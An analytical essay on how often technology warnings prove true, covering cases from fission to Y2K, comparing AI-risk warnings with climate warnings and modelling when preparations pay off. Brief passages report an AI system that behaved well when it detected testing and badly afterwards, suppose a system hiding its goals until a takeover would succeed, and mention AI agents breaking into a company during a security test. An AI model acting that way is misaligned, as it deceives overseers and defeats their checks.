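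The 32 unsettled cases matter even more. It is very hard to prove that something is harmless. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If we leave out the unsettled cases, 4 of the remaining 32 verdicts on whether a risk existed were false alarms, or one in eight. If every unsettled case turned out to be harmless, the figure would be 36 out of 64, or 56%. (Governments did not regulate all of these, so the highest possible figure by the study's own definition is somewhat lower.)

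Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are few compared with real dangers that governments ignored. But they did not count the ignored dangers the same way, so they can't really compare the two. They also suggest that false alarms may be rare because regulators mostly try to avoid them, and so act only when the evidence is strong. If so, the small number of false alarms doesn't show that governments could act on much weaker evidence without many more of them.

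### Thirteen out of 31

The sociologist Allan Mazur found a much higher share of false alarms. He studied 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had described in a 1977 book. Mazur chose old cases so that scientists would have had decades to find out who was right. He judged that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review from the research institute that published Mazur's book.

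The two studies differ partly because Mazur gave verdicts on some cases that Hansen and his co-authors left unsettled. In 1959, for example, Americans heard that cranberries might contain a weedkiller that caused cancer. Resources calls this a false alarm, while Hansen and Tickner list it as unsettled. Mazur also didn't start from warnings that people had already called overreactions.

He asked whether anyone could have told the true warnings from the false ones at the start, and he found two useful signs. Warnings were more often true when they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. They were also more often true when they appeared on their own than when the news was already full of other health scares. Warnings that journalists or campaigners had hyped were about as likely to be true as the rest.

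These signs are plausible, but one of the most important warnings in the sample didn't fit them. Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring*, was a writer with some scientific training rather than a researcher at an institution, and her readers remembered several recent health scares. A pattern found by searching through only 31 cases may also be partly luck. A better test would apply Mazur's signs to newer warnings before their outcomes are known.

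Mazur points out that acting on false alarms wastes money, frightens people and reduces the credibility regulators will need for the next warning.

### What the counts leave out

Neither study measures the base rate we most want, which is how often a new warning about technology turns out to be true. Hansen and his co-authors measured how often an accusation of overreaction was justified. Mazur measured how often warnings were valid among those that had become public controversies and that Lawless had chosen to write about. Scientists raise many other concerns that colleagues refute within weeks, and some that nobody notices until people are already ill. Even if Mazur's 31 cases were a random sample, his 58% would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%.

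Collections of missed warnings have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* draws on case studies of asbestos, "mad cow" disease and other hazards that authorities dealt with too late. Many of the delays lasted decades, and some more than a century. The British government kept telling people there was no evidence of certain dangers from mad cow disease when nobody was looking for any. This is a good reason to distrust official reassurance, but the editors chose cases in which early warnings had turned out to be right. They asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions, but got none they considered suitable.

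A count also gives every warning the same weight, though thirteen false alarms about household products might do less harm than one missed hazard that damages the atmosphere. And most of these cases involve a chemical that a government can test, restrict and later allow again, so they may reveal little about a technology that would be hard to withdraw once built. Individual cases show more about what people knew when they had to decide and whether their precautions helped.

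### Nuclear fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". That wording comes from the next day's *Times*, as quoted by Today in Science History. *Marsh of Science* (1933), a telegraphed report in New Zealand's Evening Star, made him sound more certain. In its version, experiments had "proved" such hopes to be moonshine. Rutherford had good reason to be doubtful, because the machines of the time fired protons at atoms, which used far more energy than it released. But he couldn't know what an untried method might achieve.

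Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved from Germany to London, thought of such a method that same year. If a neutron hit an atom and made it release two more neutrons, these could hit two more atoms, and the reaction would grow exponentially. Szilard realised that this might make a bomb possible, though he didn't know which element would work. Ord notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Szilard was careful to keep the idea secret.

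In 1934 Szilard took out a secret patent on the chain reaction. Physics Today (1976) reports that his British colleagues reacted badly, because they suspected that he wanted money and found the idea of secrecy in science completely alien. Katja Grace, who later ran the surveys of AI experts, studied the episode for MIRI. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she couldn't establish whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military in it, and the patent achieved neither.

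The missing element was uranium. In December 1938, Otto Hahn discovered in Germany that neutrons could split uranium atoms, and he published the result almost immediately, though he was worried about the Nazi government. Szilard wanted to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. According to Ord, only two people had thought of a chain reaction in the previous six years, but three more thought of it independently within about a week of the news about uranium.

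Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back results, but Joliot-Curie's team published two papers in the spring of 1939. The second, on 22 April, showed that splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject, and their army soon started a nuclear project. MIRI reports that Joliot-Curie's publication led several governments to start nuclear programmes.

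Grace found that Szilard did get physicists to withhold many sensitive results, and that this probably slowed the German project. The secrecy did little harm beyond delaying some publications. But it may not have mattered much, because the German project fell far behind the American one for other reasons. According to Physics World, Szilard was later glad that he had not begun his search for a chain reaction while he was in Britain, because he thought it might have helped Germany get the bomb first.

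He also tried to warn the American government. In August 1939 he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. Physics World credits the letter with eventually leading to the Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, but the connection seems weaker. Roosevelt set up a committee, but MIRI finds no sign that it caused the later expansion of the American programme. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of money, and gives more credit to Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who flew in from Britain in 1941 to find out why the Americans had not responded to a British report on the bomb. The head of the committee had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. The United States spent $15 million on the work in the first three years and $1.8 billion in the next three.

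Szilard was right about the technology twelve years before anyone used it, but his warnings had much less effect than people often assume. His fear that Germany would build the bomb first did not come true, but it would be harsh to call it a false alarm, because in 1939 nobody could know how badly the German project would go.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, making what they call recombinant DNA. They usually grew the result in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by Paul Berg of Stanford University, published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would give them DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

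Berg's group had no evidence that altered bacteria had ever harmed anyone, but they worried because each step towards harm was conceivable. The bacteria might escape from a laboratory, survive in people's bodies and pass on a dangerous gene, though nobody could say how likely this was.

Scientists apparently kept to the moratorium. In February 1975 about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Researchers would do riskier experiments in more secure laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside, and would not do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed rules in 1976 and began to relax them within about three years.

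The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments delayed most laboratories by less than a year, though the rules that followed made some experiments slow and expensive for longer. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter calling for the moratorium, later called it a mistake. Fifty years later, no recombinant bacteria from a laboratory are known to have caused an outbreak, and companies have sold human insulin made by such bacteria since 1982.

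For most experiments, the warning was almost certainly a false alarm. Researchers went on to do enormous numbers of them with only light precautions. In the late 1970s, they also tested one of the original fears directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposing mice to the bacteria. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. But American rules still require special approval for some work on toxins and antibiotic resistance, and the lack of accidents there is weaker evidence that the danger was small, because scientists never stopped taking precautions.

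### Swine flu

In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed 40 to 50 million people. Hansen and Tickner describe several reasons to expect it back the next winter. New strains usually appeared at low levels late in one flu season and caused an epidemic in the next, and no new strain was known to have appeared without a major epidemic. Some scientists also believed that epidemics came every eleven years, which made one due in 1977, or that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years.

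In March, government advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country as soon as possible. One of them suggested making the vaccine but storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The director of the Center for Disease Control thought that distributing it at that point would take too long. He had some reason to, because in the 1957 pandemic Americans had received only about a quarter of the doses before the massive outbreaks began. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million, about 3.5% of the estimated economic cost of the milder pandemic of 1968.

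Two studies then suggested that the virus was less dangerous than feared. British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. An American study on monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The programme went ahead and vaccinated about 40 million of some 200 million Americans. In December officials suspended it after reports that vaccinated people were more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By the middle of that month doctors had reported 107 cases, six of them fatal.

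The federal government spent over $100 million on the programme, and states and cities spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, which probably cost about $100 million more. Swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Four in five Americans and most people in other countries had not had the vaccine, so vaccination can't explain why the pandemic never came.

This was clearly a false alarm, but that doesn't settle whether the decision was bad. Hansen and Tickner think it is not at all obvious that Ford was wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. That seems a reasonable defence of making the vaccine, but it is a weaker defence of giving it to millions of healthy people after the new studies and with no sign of the virus spreading. The programme also led the government to set up a national system for monitoring disease and helped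 doctors learn more about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. This ozone protects people from ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, and the European Environment Agency notes that they were less hazardous in the usual ways than the chemicals they replaced. But they drift upwards until ultraviolet light breaks them apart, releasing chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

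The warning about CFCs rested on laboratory chemistry, since nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but factories went on making them for other uses. The danger then seemed to shrink. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued use would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone, but by 1984 its estimate had fallen to 2–4%.

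The next year, British scientists reported that the ozone above their Antarctic station was falling by more than a third every spring. According to the European Environment Agency, they discovered this by chance while working on something else. Models had not predicted the loss because they left out chemical reactions on the icy clouds that form in the polar cold. The scientists who gave the warning had identified the right chemicals and the right kind of damage, but not where the worst of it would happen or how soon.

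In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet firmly established what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments later agreed to stop using CFCs almost entirely. Companies found substitutes faster than many had expected. A 1997 study for the Canadian government put the treaty's benefits at about twice its costs, without counting the skin cancers it would prevent.

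The amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the air peaked in the 1990s and has fallen since. CFCs last for decades, so the hole still forms every year, and scientists don't expect it to recover until about the 2060s. When NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The treaty seems to have prevented a disaster, but it came 13 years after the warning, too late to prevent the hole. Hansen and Tickner found a book that still treated concern about ozone loss as an overreaction in 1994, seven years after the treaty.

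### The year 2000 problem

Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could confuse 2000 with 1900. Some programmers pointed this out in the 1970s, but few organisations did much about it until the 1990s. Experts knew exactly when the problem would arrive but disagreed about how much damage it would do. Some expected a few wrong bills, while others expected power cuts and bank failures.

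Companies and governments spent years checking programs for the Y2K bug and repairing or replacing them. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from about $300 billion to $600 billion, including about $100 billion in the United States. Hardly anything serious happened when the year 2000 arrived. A ground station that processed American spy-satellite data failed for a few days, and thousands of British shops had trouble with card payments just before the new year. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, so more than 150 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

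Many people concluded that the work had been a waste of money. They pointed to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which had started late and spent much less than the United States or Britain but had no major failures. Many small businesses had also done little and had few problems. If the danger had been as great as the pessimists thought, at least some of these places should have been in serious trouble.

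Defenders of the spending replied that these countries weren't a fair comparison. Russia depended less on computers than the United States did. Countries that started late could use software that American companies had already corrected and learn from other people's tests which equipment was safe to ignore. Staff could also fix small errors in a few days without telling anyone. These arguments are convincing for Russia but less so for South Korea, which was already heavily computerised.

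The dispute is partly about which danger people mean. Some of the most frightening predictions were that chips inside power stations, lifts and factory machines would stop working at midnight. These chips were everywhere, and countries that spent little left most of theirs unchecked, yet the power stayed on. This is strong evidence that the fear was exaggerated, but much weaker evidence about the large programs that calculate pensions, interest and insurance, where programmers found and fixed real date errors. Some of the money was clearly well spent and some was wasted, but nobody seems to have worked out how much of each.

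### When nothing happens

The year 2000 problem is hard to judge because a successful precaution and an unnecessary one can look exactly alike. In both cases people spend money and then nothing happens. Bayes' rule shows how much we can learn from this. Let *r* be the chance we gave beforehand that the danger was real, and *w* the chance that the precaution would prevent all visible harm if it was. After a quiet outcome, the chance that the danger was real is

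P = *r* × *w* / (*r* × *w* + 1 − *r*)

Suppose we start with a 50% chance that a threat was real, and the disaster then doesn't happen. If the precaution was 90% likely to work, that chance falls only to 47%, so we have learned almost nothing. If the precaution was only 5% likely to work, because most people never took it, the chance falls to about 5%. Swine flu is like the second case, because a programme that reached one American in five could hardly have stopped a pandemic worldwide.

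The most useful evidence therefore comes from places that faced the same danger, did nothing, and didn't benefit from other people's precautions. The last condition is a problem for the comparison with Italy and South Korea. For ozone there is no such place, because CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists had to measure the steps between CFC production and ozone loss. They could see chlorine destroying ozone over Antarctica, and the amount of chlorine in the air falling after countries stopped making CFCs. If governments had banned CFCs everywhere in 1975, the hole might never have formed, and many people would probably now remember the warning as a scare.

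People can also test an unprotected system on purpose. Before 2000, engineers could copy a program, set its clock forward and see what broke. We would have learned far more about whether the repairs were worthwhile from a public record of how many faults these tests found that would have stopped something important than we did from how little went wrong at the new year. Researchers did something similar for recombinant DNA with the experiments on mice. Such tests are worth doing before the precaution takes effect, because afterwards the unprotected system may no longer exist.

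Without evidence of this kind, people can't settle whether a warning worked or was never needed. Anyone who claims credit for preventing a disaster should be able to say which precaution prevented it and what they would have expected to happen where nobody took that precaution.

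## Is climate change a fair comparison for warnings about AI?

People who take warnings about AI seriously often compare them to warnings about climate change. Skeptics prefer to compare them to warnings about the year 2000 problem, or to preachers' predictions that the world would end on a particular date. Each side can easily find a reference class that supports what it already believed. The climate comparison is useful for exposing one bad argument and for thinking about politics, but it is weak evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe.

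### One case, many classes

Every case belongs to many classes, and each class can have a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* gives the example of meeting a bear. Most land mammals are harmless, but most carnivorous predators are dangerous, and a bear is both. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that we can't escape the problem by defining probability as something other than a frequency, because most other accounts of probability face some version of it.

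When the warning is about bears, we can easily narrow the reference class to bears and count how often they attack people, but we can't do this for AI that surpasses people at everything, because nobody has built it yet.

The choice of reference class can greatly change an estimate, as Freitas-Groff shows in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. He collected reference classes for what might happen after people build superhuman AGI, and gave the most weight to the emergence of a species much more intelligent than those before it. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, which suggests a 50% chance that AGI would wipe out humans. Averaging that 50% across all eight species of great ape lowers the estimate to 6.25%, because the other seven seem to have caused no extinctions. Averaging it across all 450 or so primate species lowers it to 0.11%.

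Freitas-Groff also used this class to estimate what share of the available resources a superhuman AGI would control after 50 years. The shares range from 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, less than one part in ten billion, to 50%. Their weighted arithmetic mean is 5.99%, about 425 times their weighted geometric mean of 0.0141%. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is found by multiplying the numbers and taking a root, so tiny numbers pull it down much further. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, while their geometric mean is 0.1%.

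The lowest of these estimates, 7.72 × 10⁻¹¹, looks like a calculation error. Freitas-Groff allows for other intelligent animals in four alternative ways, dividing by 8 great ape species, 450 primate species, 4 great ape genera or 72 primate genera. He also halves the results, because he gives equal weight to the possibility that AGI would change the world as slowly as a biological species does. Humans and the species they have domesticated make up 0.016% of the world's biomass. Dividing that by all four numbers, rather than just one, and then halving it gives the lowest estimate. Dividing by 450 alone and then halving gives about one part in 5.6 million. With that correction, the highest estimate would still be nearly three million times the lowest, though the geometric mean would be somewhat higher.

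The document also lists climate change as a known threat of human extinction. The Global Challenges Foundation gives it a one in two million chance per year of killing everyone or permanently ruining civilisation, or about 0.0025% over 50 years. Comparing AI warnings with climate warnings may therefore make AI seem more worrying, while comparing the chance of extinction makes it seem much less worrying. People who compare AI with climate change need to say whether they mean the warnings or the chance of extinction.

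### Do accurate climate warnings make AI warnings believable?

The most ambitious use of the comparison is to argue that we should believe the experts who warn about AI. One correct warning doesn't show that warnings are usually correct, so the argument depends heavily on how closely AI forecasts resemble successful climate forecasts.

Climate scientists had a mechanism they could test in a laboratory, but AI researchers have nothing similar for predicting how capable a future system will be or what goals it will have. In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, the economist Robin Hanson defends estimating the risk from historical trends, and complains that his opponents offer only uncertainty and a list of unlikely assumptions. One reply is that fairly simple programs should be able to plan their way to almost any outcome, so it may not take long to find such a program. This is an argument from mechanism,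 but it doesn't provide a date or a probability.

AI is also much harder to measure than climate change. Everyone who properly measures the amount of carbon dioxide in the air gets about the same number. There are plenty of test scores for AI, but no agreed measure of how close AGI is, let alone how dangerous it would be.

Experts also agree less about AI than about climate change. Climate campaigners could say that 97% of scientists agreed with them, but the AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament disagreed widely about the chance of extinction. A planner who deferred to their median of 3% would consider extinction unlikely, but the risk far too high to ignore.

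Comparing a young field with climate science after decades of work is a little unfair. AI warnings today are more like the cautious report that Roger Revelle's group wrote in 1965 than the projections that scientists later confirmed. But even Revelle's group had good measurements of the cause.

AI changes much faster than the climate. Forecasters can find out within months whether they correctly predicted an AI system's test score, while climate scientists had to wait decades to check a predicted warming trend. But test scores can also rise sharply within a year, as they did in mathematics, so planners may have little time to use what they learn.

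People who warn about AI may have more to gain from their warnings than climate scientists did. Exxon's scientists projected as much warming as academics did, though their employer would have preferred less. Some of the best-known AI warnings, by contrast, come from companies that build AI. These warnings invite regulation, which most companies dislike, but they also suggest to investors that the product is powerful, and strict rules may hurt smaller rivals more. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *AI Economics Must Avoid The Ethical Mistakes Of Climate Economics* argues that academic research on the economics of AI could also become politicised to suit "doomsayers", as it says climate economics did. The institute is a free-market advocacy group that has long opposed climate regulation, so it isn't neutral either. Critics also accused climate scientists of bias, but the scientists' temperature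 projections held up, so a possible motive is a good reason to check a forecast but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### Which parts of the AI warning can people check?

A warning that AI will cause a catastrophe combines several claims, and people can already test some of them.

| Claim | Could people check it by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI will do much better on tests within a year or two | Yes. Forecasters have scored many such predictions, and erred in both directions |
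| Better test scores will lead to more useful work | Partly. Company data suggest that real work lags well behind test scores |
| AI will speed up AI research | Partly. METR has an estimate for Anthropic, but some of the analysis is secret |
| AI will sometimes behave well in tests and badly elsewhere | Yes, on a small scale |
| AI will permanently escape human control | No |
| Losing control of AI would kill or disempower nearly everyone | No |

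In *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*, Alexander describes an experimental system that learned to recognise when researchers were testing it, and behaved well during the test and badly afterwards. This shows that this kind of misbehaviour can occur, but not how often it would occur in a powerful system or whether people would catch it in time.

The last two claims matter most to people who fear extinction, and a good record of forecasting test scores provides little evidence about either. Climate science has the same weakness, because its excellent record in forecasting average temperature doesn't show that anyone could predict the collapse of a civilisation. It would therefore be unfair to demand that AI researchers prove the final step while giving climate scientists credit for an earlier one, and just as wrong to treat accurate temperature forecasts as support for a claim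 about human extinction.

Some people who worry about AI think there may never be a warning that we can survive. One incident could kill everyone, and a system clever enough to take over might behave well until it was sure to succeed. If so, a lack of disasters is only weak evidence of safety. Suppose we give a 10% chance that AI is on course for catastrophe, and think that an AI on that course would cause a smaller, visible disaster first 20% of the time. If no such disaster occurs, our estimate should fall only to 8%:

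0.10 × 0.80 / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 8%

If we expected a smaller disaster 90% of the time, the estimate would fall to about 1%. (Both calculations assume that safe AI never causes a smaller disaster.) Either way, the quiet period lowers the estimate, so the possibility of a catastrophe without warning can't be a reason to think one is likely. Narayanan and Kapoor accept in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that concrete evidence may come too late. But they say that governments have to set priorities, and that they don't worry much about alien invasions.

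The claim that AI will give no warning at all also seems too strong. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. A climate campaigner writes in *Notes from the other existential risk* that many people saw this as a warning shot, while others pointed out that OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards. We may get several warnings like this without any of them settling the argument.

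### Does harm today rule out worse harm later?

Alexander uses climate change for a more modest purpose in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*. The economist Daron Acemoglu had written in the *Washington Post* that people should worry about the harm AI does now, such as lost jobs and surveillance, and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander replied that nobody would argue this way about the climate. Climate change has already made hurricanes and wildfires worse, but that is no reason to think it won't cause famines by 2100.

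A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that this is a bad analogy because later climate damage would come from more of the same warming, while today's narrow AI might never lead to superintelligence. Alexander answered that the line between narrow and general AI is less clear than it sounds. For example, the learning program AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, though it couldn't have learned to design a rocket. He expected later systems to learn ever wider ranges of tasks, but thought that giving AI something like human motivation might require a real breakthrough.

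Alexander's analogy serves his purpose, because one counterexample is enough to show that an inference is invalid. Norman is right that it isn't evidence that superintelligence is coming. That requires separate evidence about AI, which has grown since their exchange as language models have learned to write software and prove theorems.

A better argument for Acemoglu's conclusion is that the public can worry about only so many things. Alexander agrees in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* that this could make sense in principle. But showing that AI already causes harm doesn't show that worry about superintelligence crowds out worry about jobs. Some work also addresses both current harms and superintelligence. Research on how AI systems reach their decisions could reveal why a program recommends denying someone parole, and might one day reveal that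 a more capable system is hiding its goals.

### What can AI campaigners learn from climate politics?

Climate change is most useful as a source of practical lessons about how people respond to warnings. *Notes from the other existential risk* describes several mistakes the campaigner thinks the climate movement made. One was to let people believe that 1.5°C of warming was a cliff edge. Scientists had described many thresholds at different temperatures, some of which would take thousands of years to unfold. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they hadn't lost. People who warn that everything changes on the day AGI arrives could face the same problem.

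Another mistake was to treat adapting to climate change as surrender. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that faith in adaptation was "a kind of laziness", but had changed his mind by 2008. The campaigner thinks this attitude left adaptation short of money, and worries that AI safety advocates will neglect ways to limit the damage if prevention fails. The warning seems sensible, especially if more companies become able to build dangerous systems.

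The campaigner also thinks that climate activists relied too much on graphs and fear, and expected too much from disasters. Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and Pakistan's floods in 2022 didn't lead to action close to the scale of the problem. On this view, a crisis changes policy only when there is also a strong movement and a set of ideas ready to use. AI campaigners have plenty of ideas but no broad movement. Their main fear is that AI will go out of control, which worried only 27% of people in a survey by Anthropic, while 64% were worried about job losses.

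These lessons come from one person's experience, and we can't know whether a different campaign would have worked better. The campaigner also admits that the two problems differ. AI should be easier to regulate because only a few companies build the most advanced systems, whereas billions of people burn fossil fuels. But people have more to lose by restricting AI, because some hope it will cure diseases such as cancer, a benefit nobody expected from coal. The ozone treaty may be a closer match in the number of companies involved, though refrigerants were much easier to replace than AI would be.

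Dahlgren, in *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, suspects that AI safety and climate change are both mainly policy problems, where governments lack the will to act rather than the technical means. She also notes that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2025, up from 37% in 2021. Her claim about policy is much better supported for climate change, because engineers already know how to generate electricity without fossil fuels. Nobody has shown that existing safety methods would work on an AI more capable than the people checking it.

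These political lessons apply even if AI is less dangerous than campaigners believe, because a movement can make the same mistakes whether or not it is right about the danger.

### The comparisons sceptics prefer

Past predictions of the end of the world are a poor reference class for estimating how likely it is. Every one whose date has passed was wrong, but if one had been right, nobody would be here to count it. Any surviving civilisation would therefore find the same record of failure, whether the risk had been large or small. The record does show that many people have been very confident about the end of the world for bad reasons.

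Some critics add that predictions about AI resemble religious prophecies, with a sudden break in history followed by paradise or destruction, while climate scientists extrapolate from processes that people can already observe. The resemblance is a fair reason to be suspicious of how easily people accept the predictions, but it is weaker evidence about whether they are true. Dahlgren notes that climate activists use doom-laden language too, and that this didn't make the temperature projections wrong.

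People also often compare warnings about AI to past panics about technology. Victorian doctors speculated that train journeys could drive passengers mad. Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, supported public demonstrations in which alternating current killed animals. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes particles together, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had already checked and found no danger.

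These cases are good reminders to ask who is worried and what they might gain. But hardly anyone thought trains would end the world, and the people who feared the collider were not the experts on particle physics, whereas many AI experts think extinction is a real possibility. AI would fit better in a narrower class of technologies that many of their own experts thought might kill everyone, but that class is too small to give us a useful base rate.

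When people bring up a false panic, such as old fears about coffee, Alexander replies that people have also worried too little, as they did about tobacco and leaded petrol. A few false panics don't establish a rule unless someone shows that they are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. Researchers who tried to count false alarms got totals too different to settle this. Alexander also notices that his own side makes the same mistake when it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. An example is very weak evidence if it was chosen because it supports a view. The same is true of climate change, which people bring up because the warning came true.

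The sceptics' best reference class is general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which people can use in almost every industry. AI is clearly one of them, and they usually take decades to transform an economy. Freitas-Groff estimates that about 14% of major inventions turn out to be transformative, though he had to judge which ones counted. The slow effects of earlier general-purpose technologies are a good reason to expect AI's economic effects to take longer than we might expect from its test scores.

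The comparison is much less informative about loss of control, which might need only one system inside one company. Alexander accepts that AI resembles electricity in some ways, since governments can use both for surveillance. But he argues that a superintelligent AI, unlike electricity, would act on its own. If he is right, the history of electricity is a poor guide to the worst risks, and we can't find out whether he is right by studying electricity.

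### How to compare fairly

Critics call this kind of argument "reference-class tennis", because each side keeps answering the other with a new reference class. Freitas-Groff thinks the exercise is still worthwhile, because some classes are more plausible than others and people can at least see which ones produce a high or low estimate. In his results, the worry about AI depends heavily on how much weight we give to what humans did to other animals.

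A fair comparison should begin with a question precise enough to investigate, such as "How often do warnings come true when scientists understand the mechanism?" The question "Are AI warnings like climate warnings?" is too vague. Researchers should choose the reference classes and the rules for including cases before looking at the outcomes, and they should include warnings that failed. They should then publish the weight they give each class and keep any adjustment for what is special about AI separate from the base rate.

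The table shows why the weights have to be public. It uses illustrative weights to combine three of Freitas-Groff's 50-year averages for extinction: 6.69% from newly intelligent species, 0.00539% from known extinction threats and 3.94% from threatening inventions. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so the last figure depends heavily on his starting assumption.

| Weight on species, known threats and inventions | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
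|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 4.1% | 0.71% |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 1.5% | 0.04% |

The arithmetic mean is the right choice if the weights are our probabilities that each class gives the true risk. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the species class does so must put the risk at 0.67% or more, however low the other figures are. The geometric mean makes more sense if we treat the figures as rough measurements of the same quantity.

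The arithmetic mean is also easy to manipulate, since anyone can raise the result by adding one alarming class. People who add a class should have to explain why AI belongs in it, and accept the same kind of reasoning when someone else adds a reassuring one. Freitas-Groff calls his work rough and doesn't want anyone to treat it as final, but he published his spreadsheet and invited readers to change the weights, so someone who thinks his estimate is too high or too low can point to the number they would change.

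## When does preparing early cost less than preparing late?

A planner only needs to know whether a danger is likely enough to justify the cost of preparing. A cheap preparation against a huge loss can be worthwhile even if the danger is improbable, so people with very different forecasts can sometimes agree on what to do. Deciding when to start is harder. Waiting saves money and may bring better information, but the danger might arrive before the preparations are ready.

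### Is a preparation worth its cost?

Suppose a preparation costs *C* and would remove a share *r* of a loss *L*. If the danger has a probability *p*, preparing prevents an average loss of *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth paying for if

p > C / (rL)

For example, an emergency plan might cost $1 billion and halve a loss of $200 billion. The threshold is then 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1%.

Most preparations that pass this test may still turn out to be unnecessary. If a government made 100 such plans against unrelated dangers, each with a 2% chance of occurring, it would spend $100 billion, and about 98 of the plans would be unnecessary. The other two would together save about $200 billion. Someone who counted only the unnecessary plans would think the government had wasted its money.

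A forecaster's poor record matters to the decision only if correcting for it moves the forecast across the threshold. A planner who cuts a forecast from 50% to 20% because past forecasts failed should still pay for the $1 billion plan. If the plan cost $30 billion, the threshold would be 30%, and the same cut would reverse the decision.

People can easily forget *r* when they argue about *p* and *L*. If the plan removed only 1% of the loss, the threshold would be 50%, so the size of a danger doesn't by itself justify spending money on a plan that hardly reduces it.

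In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones makes a more elaborate version of this calculation. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. On that basis, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country produces per person in a year. Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in about a decade, that half of this risk can't be removed at any price, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

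Jones also ran ten million simulations with other assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP but was zero in a third of the runs, mostly when the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. He gave no weight to future generations; including them would have raised the figures. But he had little evidence for the ranges he chose for how well spending works, since nobody has measured how much safety a billion dollars buys. His results therefore support measuring that much more strongly than they support spending 8% of GDP.

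### Should the planner start now or wait a year?

Even a worthwhile preparation may be better started later. If the planner waits a year, the money can earn interest at a rate *d*. There is also some chance, *q*, that the planner will learn during the year that the preparation is useless and never have to pay for it. Waiting therefore saves about (*d* + *q*)*C*. But it also leaves one year without protection. If the chance that the technology arrives in that year is *f*, waiting costs *f* × *r* × *L* on average. The planner should start now if

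f × r × L > (d + q) × C

The table compares two preparations, with a 4% interest rate, a 10% chance of learning that the preparation is useless, and a 2% chance that the technology arrives in the unprotected year.

| | Cheap plan | Costly programme |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss it would prevent | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Saved by waiting a year | $0.14 billion | $2.8 billion |
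| Average loss from waiting a year | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Better choice | Start now | Wait |

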